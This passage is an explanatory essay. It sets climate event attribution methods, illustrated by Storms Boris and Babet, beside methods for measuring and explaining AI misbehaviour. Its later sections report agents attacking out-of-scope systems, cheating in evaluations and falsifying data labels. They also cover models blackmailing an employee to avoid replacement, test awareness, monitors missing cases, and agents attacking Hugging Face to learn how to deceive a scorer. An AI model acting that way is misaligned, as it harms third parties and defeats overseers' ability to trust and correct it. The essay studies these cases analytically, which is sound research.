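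### Assuming no change, or estimating the total

In his lecture slides *Storyline approach to extreme event characterization*, Shepherd uses the 2014 floods to argue for storylines. In his reading, the frequency of the zonal pattern changed either a great deal or not at all, depending on the assumed sea temperatures, and this determines whether the flood risk is higher or lower. Scientists have not agreed whether a persistent jet stream like that of 2014 becomes more or less likely with warming. He therefore repeats his advice to assume no change in circulation, so that uncertainty about the winds does not hide the effect of moister air.

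Shepherd is right that the sea temperatures are the main source of uncertainty. But his summary leaves out the role of snow, and the best estimate from all the simulations combined lies between his two extremes.

Schaller and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that a full risk assessment has to include both thermodynamic and circulation changes. The owner of a house by the Thames needs to know their combined effect, because the house floods just as badly whether the extra water comes from moister air or from more frequent westerly winds. In the German floods of 2013, changes in circulation appeared to cancel the effect of moister air. An estimate that ignored circulation changes would therefore have been too high for those floods, and probably too low for southern England.

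Assuming zero change in the circulation is also not neutral, because zero is one value from a range. For low pressure northwest of Scotland, that range extends from no change to more than a doubling. In a later talk, Shepherd instead describes the storyline approach as leaving open whether climate change affected the circulation. This is easier to defend, provided that researchers tell their readers that the result is not the total effect of climate change.

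Researchers can also develop several storylines with different changes in circulation. Shepherd's slides include four for winter drying around the Mediterranean, any of which could be true. Schaller and colleagues' 11 warming patterns could be used the same way. A planner could then see how much the flood risk would rise under each pattern, and which facts about the Atlantic would narrow the range of estimates.

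### Searching past weather for circulation analogues

Researchers can compare similar days from the past, known as circulation analogues, to study changes in a particular kind of storm without simulating it. *The influence of the Atlantic Multidecadal Variability on Storm Babet-like events* (Thompson, Philip and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Storm Babet, which caused severe flooding in Britain and Ireland in October 2023.

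The team began with a map of sea-level pressure on 20 October 2023, covering western Europe and the nearby Atlantic. They compared it with the map for every other autumn day since 1950. For each pair of maps, they calculated the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pressure at all points. They converted this distance, D, into a similarity score:

S = 1 − D / D_max

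where D_max is the largest distance found. A perfect match scores 1 and the least similar day scores 0.

They then divided the record into an earlier and a later period and took the best-matching 1% of days from each, which was 20 to 27 days. They chose days at least five days apart so that one long storm would not be counted several times. They averaged the pressure maps in each set and compared the averages. A difference suggests that storms of this type have changed in strength. Researchers can compare rain or wind in the same way, or count good matches in each period to look for a change in frequency.

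The method can reveal an effect that a simple average would miss. The European winter of 2010 was cold, but Shepherd cites an analogue study that found it was less cold than past winters with similar circulation.

But comparing two periods does not show what caused the difference between them. The Babet team compared 1979–2002 with 2001–2023, then 1950–1981 with 1992–2023, and found opposite trends over the UK. The team suspected that the cause was the Atlantic Multidecadal Variability, a slow alternation between warmer and cooler phases of the North Atlantic. They estimated that a close match to Babet's pressure pattern occurs about once every four years in the warm phase and once every 31 years in the cool phase, a ratio of about 7.5. Comparing a mostly cool period with a mostly warm one could therefore show a large change that has little to do with greenhouse gases.

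The figure of 7.5 is uncertain. The team smoothed the data over ten years, which leaves only about six independent values between 1955 and 2017, so the link is weaker than its reported significance suggests. They also acknowledge that human emissions, especially of sulphate particles, may partly drive the Atlantic's phases, in which case some of the apparently natural change would be human-caused.

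A similar pressure pattern does not guarantee similar rain either. The analogues of Babet reproduced its strong winds over the North Sea and, more weakly, its heavy rain over northeast Scotland, but not its heavy rain over England and Wales.

### Making a model follow the observed winds

Spectral nudging gives a much closer match. Researchers run a climate model and keep pulling its large-scale winds towards the winds that really blew. The equation for the wind gains an extra term:

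change in wind = change calculated by the model − (u − u_obs) / τ

Here u is the model's wind, u_obs is the observed wind, and τ is a time that sets the strength of the pull. A shorter τ makes the model follow the observations more closely. The method is called spectral because researchers first split the winds into broad and fine patterns, as a sound can be split into low and high notes, and nudge only the broad ones. Smaller features such as individual updraughts remain free to develop.

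To attribute an event, researchers take starting states from long simulations of the present climate and of a cooler one. They run the model from each and nudge the winds in both runs towards the same observations. Temperature, moisture and the ocean evolve freely, so the air in the cooler run is colder and drier, but the storm follows nearly the same course. The difference in rain or temperature between the runs is the estimated effect of warming. The starting states have already adjusted to their climates, which avoids the slow adjustment that Leach and colleagues had to correct for in their forecasts.

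Regional re-simulation, the method Pall and colleagues used for Colorado, lets the winds differ somewhat between the two climates. Spectral nudging keeps the large-scale winds nearly identical in both, which isolates the thermodynamic effect more cleanly but excludes any change in circulation by design.

Nudged simulations can also show whether warming has a stronger effect in some weather patterns than in others. Shepherd's slides include simulations he produced with Linda van Garderen and Frauke Feser of the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heat waves. In the Russian event, the effect of human-caused warming was much larger than usual. The simple bell-curve example for Russia, in which warming adds the same amount to every July, may therefore understate how much it added to July 2010.

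### Storm Boris

Storm Boris brought record rainfall to large parts of central and eastern Europe in September 2024, with the worst effects in Austria, Czechia and Hungary. Four research groups studied it within a few months. Thompson and colleagues compare the results in their review of attribution methods.

| Method and group | What the group compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic (World Weather Attribution) | Four-day rain, present climate and one 1.3 °C cooler | Twice as likely, 7% wetter |
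| Analogues (World Weather Attribution) | Frequency of similar patterns, 1950–2024 | No change |
| Analogues (ClimaMeter) | Similar two-day patterns, 1979–2001 and 2001–2023 | Up to 20% wetter, with a deeper low |
| Spectral nudging (Athanase and colleagues) | The storm itself, present climate and one 1.3 °C cooler | 9% wetter, over a larger area |
| Regional re-simulation (the Dutch weather institute KNMI) | The storm itself, present climate and one 1.5 °C cooler | 7.5% wetter, over a larger area |

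In the two analogue studies, World Weather Attribution estimated how often patterns like Boris's occur, while ClimaMeter, a group that specializes in rapid analogue studies, estimated how intense they are when they do. The results are compatible, because such patterns could be as frequent as before and still bring more rain. Thompson and colleagues add that the groups also searched different regions and matched different variables, which could have made their results seem to conflict even if they had asked the same question.

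The 20% figure needs the most caution. It is an upper value, and the midpoints of the two periods are only about 22 years apart. The world warmed by roughly half a degree in that time, which lets air hold 3% to 4% more water. Most of a 20% increase would therefore have to come from stronger storms, natural variability or the particular days that matched. ClimaMeter attributed the heavier rain partly to natural variability.

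The other three estimates of intensity agree more closely. Air can hold 7% more water per degree of warming, or about 9% more when it is 1.3 °C warmer, which matches the nudged simulations. The probabilistic estimate and the regional re-simulation both correspond to about 5% per degree of global warming.

In *Unconditional apples and conditional oranges*, Buschow (2025) questions whether such figures can be compared at all. The 7% is unconditional, while the 9% and 7.5% are conditional on the pattern of one storm. Agreement between them therefore may not mean that the circulation has stayed the same.

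A calculation shows why this conclusion would be too strong. As in the calculation for Harvey, the PR is roughly a fixed power of the factor by which rain increases. The probabilistic result for Boris implies a power of about 10, because 1.07 to the power of 10 is about 2. Suppose that all such extreme rain comes from storms like Boris, and that warming makes each one 9% wetter. The table shows what a probabilistic study would find if the storms had also become more or less frequent.

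| Change in the frequency of such storms | PR for extreme rain | Increase in extreme rain at a given rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 1.2 | 2% |
| 17% fewer | 2.0 | 7% |
| No change | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50% more | 3.6 | 14% |

The nudged simulations would give 9% in every row. A 17% fall in the number of storms would lower the probabilistic estimate of intensity by only two percentage points, and the studies' different dates, regions and baselines could easily cause a difference of that size. Close agreement on intensity is therefore evidence that the storms' frequency hasn't halved, but it can't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

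The direct evidence on how often storms like Boris occur comes from World Weather Attribution's search for analogues, which found no change. But the search had few close matches to compare, so it could easily have missed a moderate change. The doubled likelihood of such heavy rain doesn't show that these storms have become more common, because the extra rain in each storm could account for the whole increase.

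*A Multimethod Attribution Analysis of Spain's 2024 Extreme Precipitation Event* reports a similar division for the rain that killed hundreds of people in Spain in October 2024. It combines methods with different degrees of conditioning. The methods gave different but reconcilable answers about frequency and severity, and they showed a consistent effect of climate change once the researchers took the atmospheric conditions into account. As with the European summers, a clearer result from conditioning does not mean that such atmospheric patterns have become more frequent.

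### Storm Babet and the sign of the answer

Researchers disagree about more than the size of climate change's effect on Storm Babet. The storm's heavy rain on 17 and 18 October 2023 contributed to flooding in Midleton, County Cork, Ireland. World Weather Attribution's probabilistic study, *Climate change made the extreme rainfall associated with flooding in Midleton, Ireland*, estimated that two-day October rain this heavy had become more than twice as likely and about 13% more intense.

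Farther east, the role of warming was less clear. ClimaMeter's *2023/10/20 Storms Babet & Aline* (2023) covers Babet and Aline, which reached southern England, France and Spain at the same time. The group concluded that natural variability had probably influenced both the pressure pattern and the increase in rain. This fits the later finding that the phase of the Atlantic strongly affects how often such patterns occur.

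In *A comparison of storyline attribution methods for a midlatitude cyclone*, Ermis, Thompson and colleagues (2025) then used Babet to compare three storyline methods (analogues, regional re-simulation and forecast-based attribution) with a probabilistic one. They concluded that storyline methods are better suited to questions about severity, but that researchers need probabilistic methods to estimate changes in frequency.

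Ermis, Thompson and colleagues reported a more serious problem a year later in their conference summary, *Multi-method extreme event attribution* (2026). They state that the methods differ in how closely they reproduce the observed weather, and that this can change the sign of the result when the effect of climate change on an event is uncertain. One method could then suggest that warming made an event more severe, and another that warming made it less severe. The summary doesn't give the conflicting figures or name the methods that produced them. The University of Oxford's *Shirin Ermis* page lists a full paper by the team, *Contrasting Extreme Event Attribution Frameworks in the Case of Midlatitude Storm Babet 2023* (2026).

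A small error in a storm's position could reverse a result. Suppose a storm drops 100 mm of rain on a river basin, and warming makes the storm 7% wetter. If its track stays the same, the basin receives 107 mm. But if the track in the warmer simulation is slightly farther north, the basin might receive only 80 mm while the next one receives more. Researchers who measured rain over the first basin would report a decrease of 20%, although the storm as a whole had become wetter. The decrease is a real effect of warming only if warming moved the track, and not if the two simulations diverged by chance.

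Analogues carry a related risk because they can differ from the storm being studied. The analogues of Storm Babet lack its heavy rain over England and Wales, so any trend in their rainfall there is a trend in other storms, which may have changed differently. This analogue study and a well-matched re-simulation both count as storyline studies, but they are conditional on different weather.

Forecast-based attribution lets a storm respond to warming, so it can include changes in the storm's own winds. Researchers have used it for Storm Eunice, which struck Europe in February 2022. According to an abstract on the same University of Oxford page, in forecasts that started from an identical weather pattern, warming measurably increased the storm's severity and added nearly €2 billion to the estimated insured losses. The result is still conditional on that pattern.

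Buschow and colleagues say current best practice is to combine several methods and state what each one held fixed. *Why do we need multiple methods for extreme event attribution?* (Thompson, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which Shepherd co-authored, also calls for combining results. The Babet case shows that researchers also need to check that both methods reproduced a storm's track and put the rain in the right place before comparing their estimates for it.

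## How often AI models misbehave: claims about rates

Researchers who study misbehaviour by AI models can estimate how often a model misbehaves across many situations, or take one situation as given and ask why the model misbehaved in it. Researchers who study storms face the same choice. Frequency estimates correspond to the probabilistic approach, because they describe a class of events and don't explain any single one. The AI testers in this section don't compare their work with weather attribution, so this is only an analogy, but it helps to show what their figures mean.

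Many of the published rates come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests advanced models. It often tests them as agents, which use software tools to work on a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Each attempt at a task is called a run, and the rate is the share of runs in which a given kind of misbehaviour occurs.

### A ratio between two models

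Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it cybersecurity tasks in a simulation with no access to real systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

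Dividing 29.2% by 6.3% gives 4.6, which is calculated like a probability ratio but doesn't isolate the effect of one cause. Climate scientists simulate the factual and counterfactual worlds with the same model and change only the suspected cause. Astra and Sol differ in their training and abilities, so the ratio combines the effects of all these differences. The corresponding FAR would be 0.78, but it couldn't be attributed to any single cause.

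Greater ability alone could produce such a ratio. Suppose both models begin an attack in 40% of runs, but Astra completes 73% of its attacks and Sol completes 16%. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%, even though the two models were equally inclined to attack.

The ratio's uncertainty depends on how many times AISI ran each model. With 48 runs of each, the published percentages would correspond to 14 and 3 attacks, and the 95% range for the ratio would be about 1.4 to 15. With 480 runs of each, the range would be about 3.2 to 6.8.

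To isolate a cause, testers have to change one thing and keep the model the same. AISI did this with Astra's instructions, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked targets there in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The ratio is 30, with a 95% range of about 7 to 120 if the runs are independent. Because AISI chose the instructions itself, this comparison also meets the exogeneity assumption of Hannart and colleagues. It is much better evidence about a cause than the ratio of 4.6. (Neither account explains why the rate is 12% in one and 29.2% in the other. The scenarios, the scoring or the version of the model may have differed.)

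The same change can have different effects on different models. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave models workplace tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. Adding the policy reduced Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### What counts as an event

As in weather attribution, the rate of misbehaviour can depend heavily on how researchers define the event. AI testers define it by choosing the models, tasks, safeguards and scoring rule.

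AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The overall rate is 8% (95% interval about 4.5% to 14%), but it combines models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
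|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it could have expected about 26 runs with such actions instead of 10. The 8% rate therefore depends on the mix of models AISI used.

The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. Eden and colleagues had the same problem with neighbouring rain gauges in Colorado.

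The test conditions made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI says it does not yet know how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

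A reported rate of misbehaviour depends on which behaviour the scoring rule counts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as trying to reach a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. An AI monitor reads the record of each run and labels any cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%.

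AISI describes these rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. If it caught four fifths of Sol's attempts and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 16%. A monitor that misses a larger share of cases in one model than in another would also distort the ratio of their measured rates.

### Tests in which the ranking reverses

Sol misbehaved more often than Astra in most of OpenAI's own tests. The table compares three of them with AISI's simulation.

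| Test | Event counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio of Astra to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Completed attack on a target out of scope | 6.3% | 29.2% | 4.6 |
| Very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut (OpenAI) | Substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Office tasks blocked by a warning (OpenAI) | Attempt to get around the warning | 64% | 19% | 0.3 |
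| Replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | Serious misbehaviour flagged by a monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.47 |

The results are compatible because each test covers a different class of events, just as extreme rain in Colorado could become less frequent in September and more frequent over the whole year. Sol's rate varies by a factor of almost 500 between tests. Calling Astra better or worse behaved than Sol makes little sense without naming the kind of task and misbehaviour.

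The replayed coding tasks are the closest of the four to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models produce a new final turn. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 for serious misbehaviour, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

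OpenAI used the same tasks for both models because rates from real use would also reflect differences in what people ask each model to do. Each replay is like a forecast that starts from the observed weather, since both models begin from the same situation. Averaging the replays over all the tasks, however, gives an estimated rate for the whole class. The method can miss some misbehaviour because it regenerates only the final turn. It would not show misbehaviour that resulted from something Astra would have done ten steps earlier, just as Pall and colleagues' simulations could not show a change in the frequency of the weather they imposed.

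The ratio depends on the threshold, as it does for heat waves. For minor misbehaviour, the monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's, a ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.47. Although Astra was flagged less often overall, it received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The monitor may also have been worse at detecting misbehaviour by Astra. It relied partly on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in serious flags may therefore reflect missed cases. But missed cases would explain the whole drop only if the monitor were less than half as likely to detect serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol.

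### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so by the usual 95% standard the test rules out only rates above 3%. At a rate of 3%, a million sessions would contain about 30,000 cases of misbehaviour. If a tester reports "no misbehaviour found" and a reader takes it to mean "no misbehaviour", they make the mistake that Trenberth complained about in attribution studies.

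For any large number of clean runs n, the upper limit is about 3/n. The table shows how slowly it falls.

| Runs without misbehaviour | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible cases in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A small test can much more easily show that a behaviour is common than that it is rare. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a newer version of Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. That result rules out a success rate below about 78%, whereas 12 runs without misbehaviour would rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 22%.

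Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in one of the larger tests of the model. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule above, the underlying rate with those instructions could still be as high as 0.015%.

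That limit applies only to the situations Apollo tested. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, and more runs do not fix this. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

A model that recognizes a test might misbehave less because it expects someone to check its work, or more because it believes that nothing real is at stake. AISI's simulation results would be much weaker evidence about real systems if Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as simulated. But OpenAI's system card notes that models in earlier real incidents had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of scope.

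OpenAI checked whether test awareness could explain the difference in the replayed coding tasks. When it left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

AISI also tests whether models sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. AISI found no sabotage by Astra in the unprompted version of this test. The result covers a narrow set of behaviours, and the same model had attacked out-of-scope targets when AISI gave it a different kind of task.

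### Forecasting rare failures from the largest probabilities

A company can't run three million tests for every behaviour it worries about. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the GEV distribution, to extrapolate from a much smaller test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the model fails. They can estimate this by sampling many responses to the same query or, for a specific output, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer then provides information even if nobody sees that answer.

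They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and has no upper limit. They then fit a straight line to the highest scores in the test:

ln(share of queries with a score above s) ≈ a − bs

A straight line means the share falls exponentially as the score rises, as in the tail of a GEV distribution with ξ = 0. The worst of n queries should reach the score at which the extended line gives a share of 1/n. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. The table uses invented numbers with a factor of two thirds.

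| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures here, and that result would rule out only failure rates above about 3,000 per million queries. If the line holds, the probabilities in its tail add up to only about one failure per million queries. But the worst query in that million fails once in 15 attempts, so a user who keeps repeating it will probably get the harmful answer soon, even though the average failure rate is low.

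Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. They report that it could forecast these behaviours over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used to fit the line. This is good evidence that the tail is often regular enough to extrapolate. But they checked forecasts from small samples against larger samples of the same kind of query, which is easier than predicting what happens after a model's release.

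The forecast can be wrong if the line bends beyond the tested range. If the factor in the example rose from two thirds to 0.8 beyond 1,000 queries, the worst of a million queries would fail once in about 110 attempts instead of once in 15. Because the scores have no upper limit, the method at least avoids the error made by the fitted curves that implied the 2021 heat wave was impossible.

Changes in the queries are harder to account for. The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same population as the test queries, but users who want a harmful answer will keep changing their wording until something works. OpenAI's replays need less extrapolation because they start from a large sample of real tasks, but they have the same problem. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from outside users' tasks, and recommends using the results mainly as a signal about risk inside the company.

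The most serious danger is a kind of failure that the test misses entirely. Suppose one query in 100,000 triggers a separate fault that nearly always causes misbehaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including such a query, and the fault can't be inferred from the scores of the other queries. A million queries would include about ten. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues raised a similar objection to the statistics of the 2021 heat wave.

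AISI designed its simulation of out-of-scope attacks after seeing models make such attacks in real incidents. It says that finding failures that have not occurred in earlier models is an urgent and open technical question.

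## Why an AI model misbehaved: claims about one scenario or incident

To explain a single case of misbehaviour, researchers can hold the situation fixed, change the suspected cause and see what happens, as Pall and colleagues did with the Colorado storm. For an AI model, the situation is the prompt, the available tools and whatever the model has written so far. The suspected cause might be a threat in the prompt, a sentence in the model's reasoning or a part of its training. As in storyline attribution, the result is conditional on that situation.

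### The blackmail scenario

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models as assistants in a fictional company. The model reads company emails showing that it is about to be taken offline and replaced, and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79% of the time.

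These rates apply to a situation that researchers built to produce the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that the researchers acknowledge this in their supplementary material. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Suppose a model blackmails in 80% of such situations, and one work session in ten million (an invented figure) resembles the scenario. The model would blackmail in about 8 of every 100 million sessions. If such situations were 100 times as common, it would do so in about 800, but the rate in the experiment would still be 80%.

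Researchers can test whether the threat of replacement causes the blackmail by removing the threat and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 runs end in blackmail with the threat and 2 of 100 without it. Hannart and colleagues' formulas give a probability of necessity of 1 − 0.02/0.80, or 0.975, and a probability of sufficiency of 1 − 0.20/0.98, or 0.80. In the Russian example, warming had a probability of sufficiency near zero because an extreme July also needs very unusual weather. The blackmail scenario already contains everything else that blackmail requires, so adding the threat can be almost sufficient.

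A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it treats the scenario as real. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning described the scenario as a real deployment than when it described it as a test. But this compares runs in which the reasoning happened to differ, so in Pearl's notation it gives P(E|C), not P(E|do(C)). Something earlier in the reasoning could have influenced both the description and the decision to attempt blackmail.

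### Removing a sentence from the reasoning

In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes write that their survival comes first, which a reader may take for the motive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such sentences affect the outcome. They collected 80 chains of thought that led to blackmail, 20 from each of four openly available models. For each sentence, they kept the text before it and had the model write 100 new continuations. Models often return to a deleted idea a few lines later, so the team repeated the process until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text.

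Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed the outcomes. The team measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and found values of about 0.001 to 0.003. At a divergence of 0.003, the share of runs ending in blackmail can change by at most about 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the employee about his affair, had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are mostly rationalizations, and that self-preservation may not drive the blackmail.

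The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The team removed sentences about the threat but left the threat itself in the prompt, so it could still lead to blackmail through the planning sentences, even if the model never wrote about survival. The team also kept the text before the removed sentence, which may be a mediator, like July's temperature in the example of a hot August. Holding that text fixed hides any effect of the threat that has already passed through it.

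Another experiment in the same paper shows that a cause can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 on which the hint clearly worked. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied it piece by piece into a prompt without the hint. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so someone reading the reasoning would probably not have noticed its influence.

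### Changing the training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. They considered three possible explanations: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had bad side effects, or the safety training left a gap. The team thinks a gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools that agents use. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

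To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, which suggests the other names weakened the influence of its safety training. They also gave the model different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, one of them about blackmail.

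| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most informative, because the advice looks very different from the test scenarios. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

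These experiments are good evidence about what prevents the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused it. A drug can cure an illness that wasn't caused by a lack of the drug. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes a more definite statement from Anthropic, that the original cause was probably internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving. Researchers could test that claim directly by removing such text from the training data and retraining the model, whereas Kutasov and colleagues added stories about good AIs.

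According to heise, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation. However, a good result in one scenario may not extend to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. In later simulations of AI agents at work, Anthropic found four other kinds of failure: altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting for the agent.

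### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The test wasn't designed to provoke such an attack, so investigators had to work backwards from what happened. Shepherd compared the storyline approach to this kind of accident investigation. Methods for investigating AI incidents are still new. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft EU code of practice called for root cause analysis of incidents before the EU had described how to do it.

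Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. In August, after six days at OpenAI, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research (both organizations study risks from AI) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

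Many of the agents could not solve their tasks in the intended way. They had found other ways to produce the correct answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer did not actually read those records.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other records for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a search for solutions and a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. In both accounts, the agents were seeking a passing score, but the accounts differ mainly over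 what the agents hoped to find.

The joint report has more detailed evidence on that narrower question, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the tagging. The investigators found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was analysing, which may have made their account too charitable. The experiment with hints is another reason for caution, since an agent's reasoning can leave out something that influenced it.

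Rerunning the agents could have tested these explanations, but about 95% of them used an internal research model that the investigators could not query, and OpenAI had shut it down in July. A useful test would be to tell the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If their mistaken belief was necessary for the attack, most of them should submit the answers they already have. This is plausible, but so far it is only inferred from their reasoning.

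OpenAI reports stronger evidence about the role of impossible tasks. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility, because some unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents may also have spent longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board.

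After the incident, OpenAI changed a suspected cause in one experiment. It used a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of these tasks. When the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its coding product, the rate was less than 1% of the rate without them. In that evaluation, the absence of these safeguards was necessary for more than 99% of the attacks. But OpenAI calls the result preliminary, doesn't name the model and changed both safeguards together. The result suggests how to prevent such attacks but doesn't show why the agents began this one.

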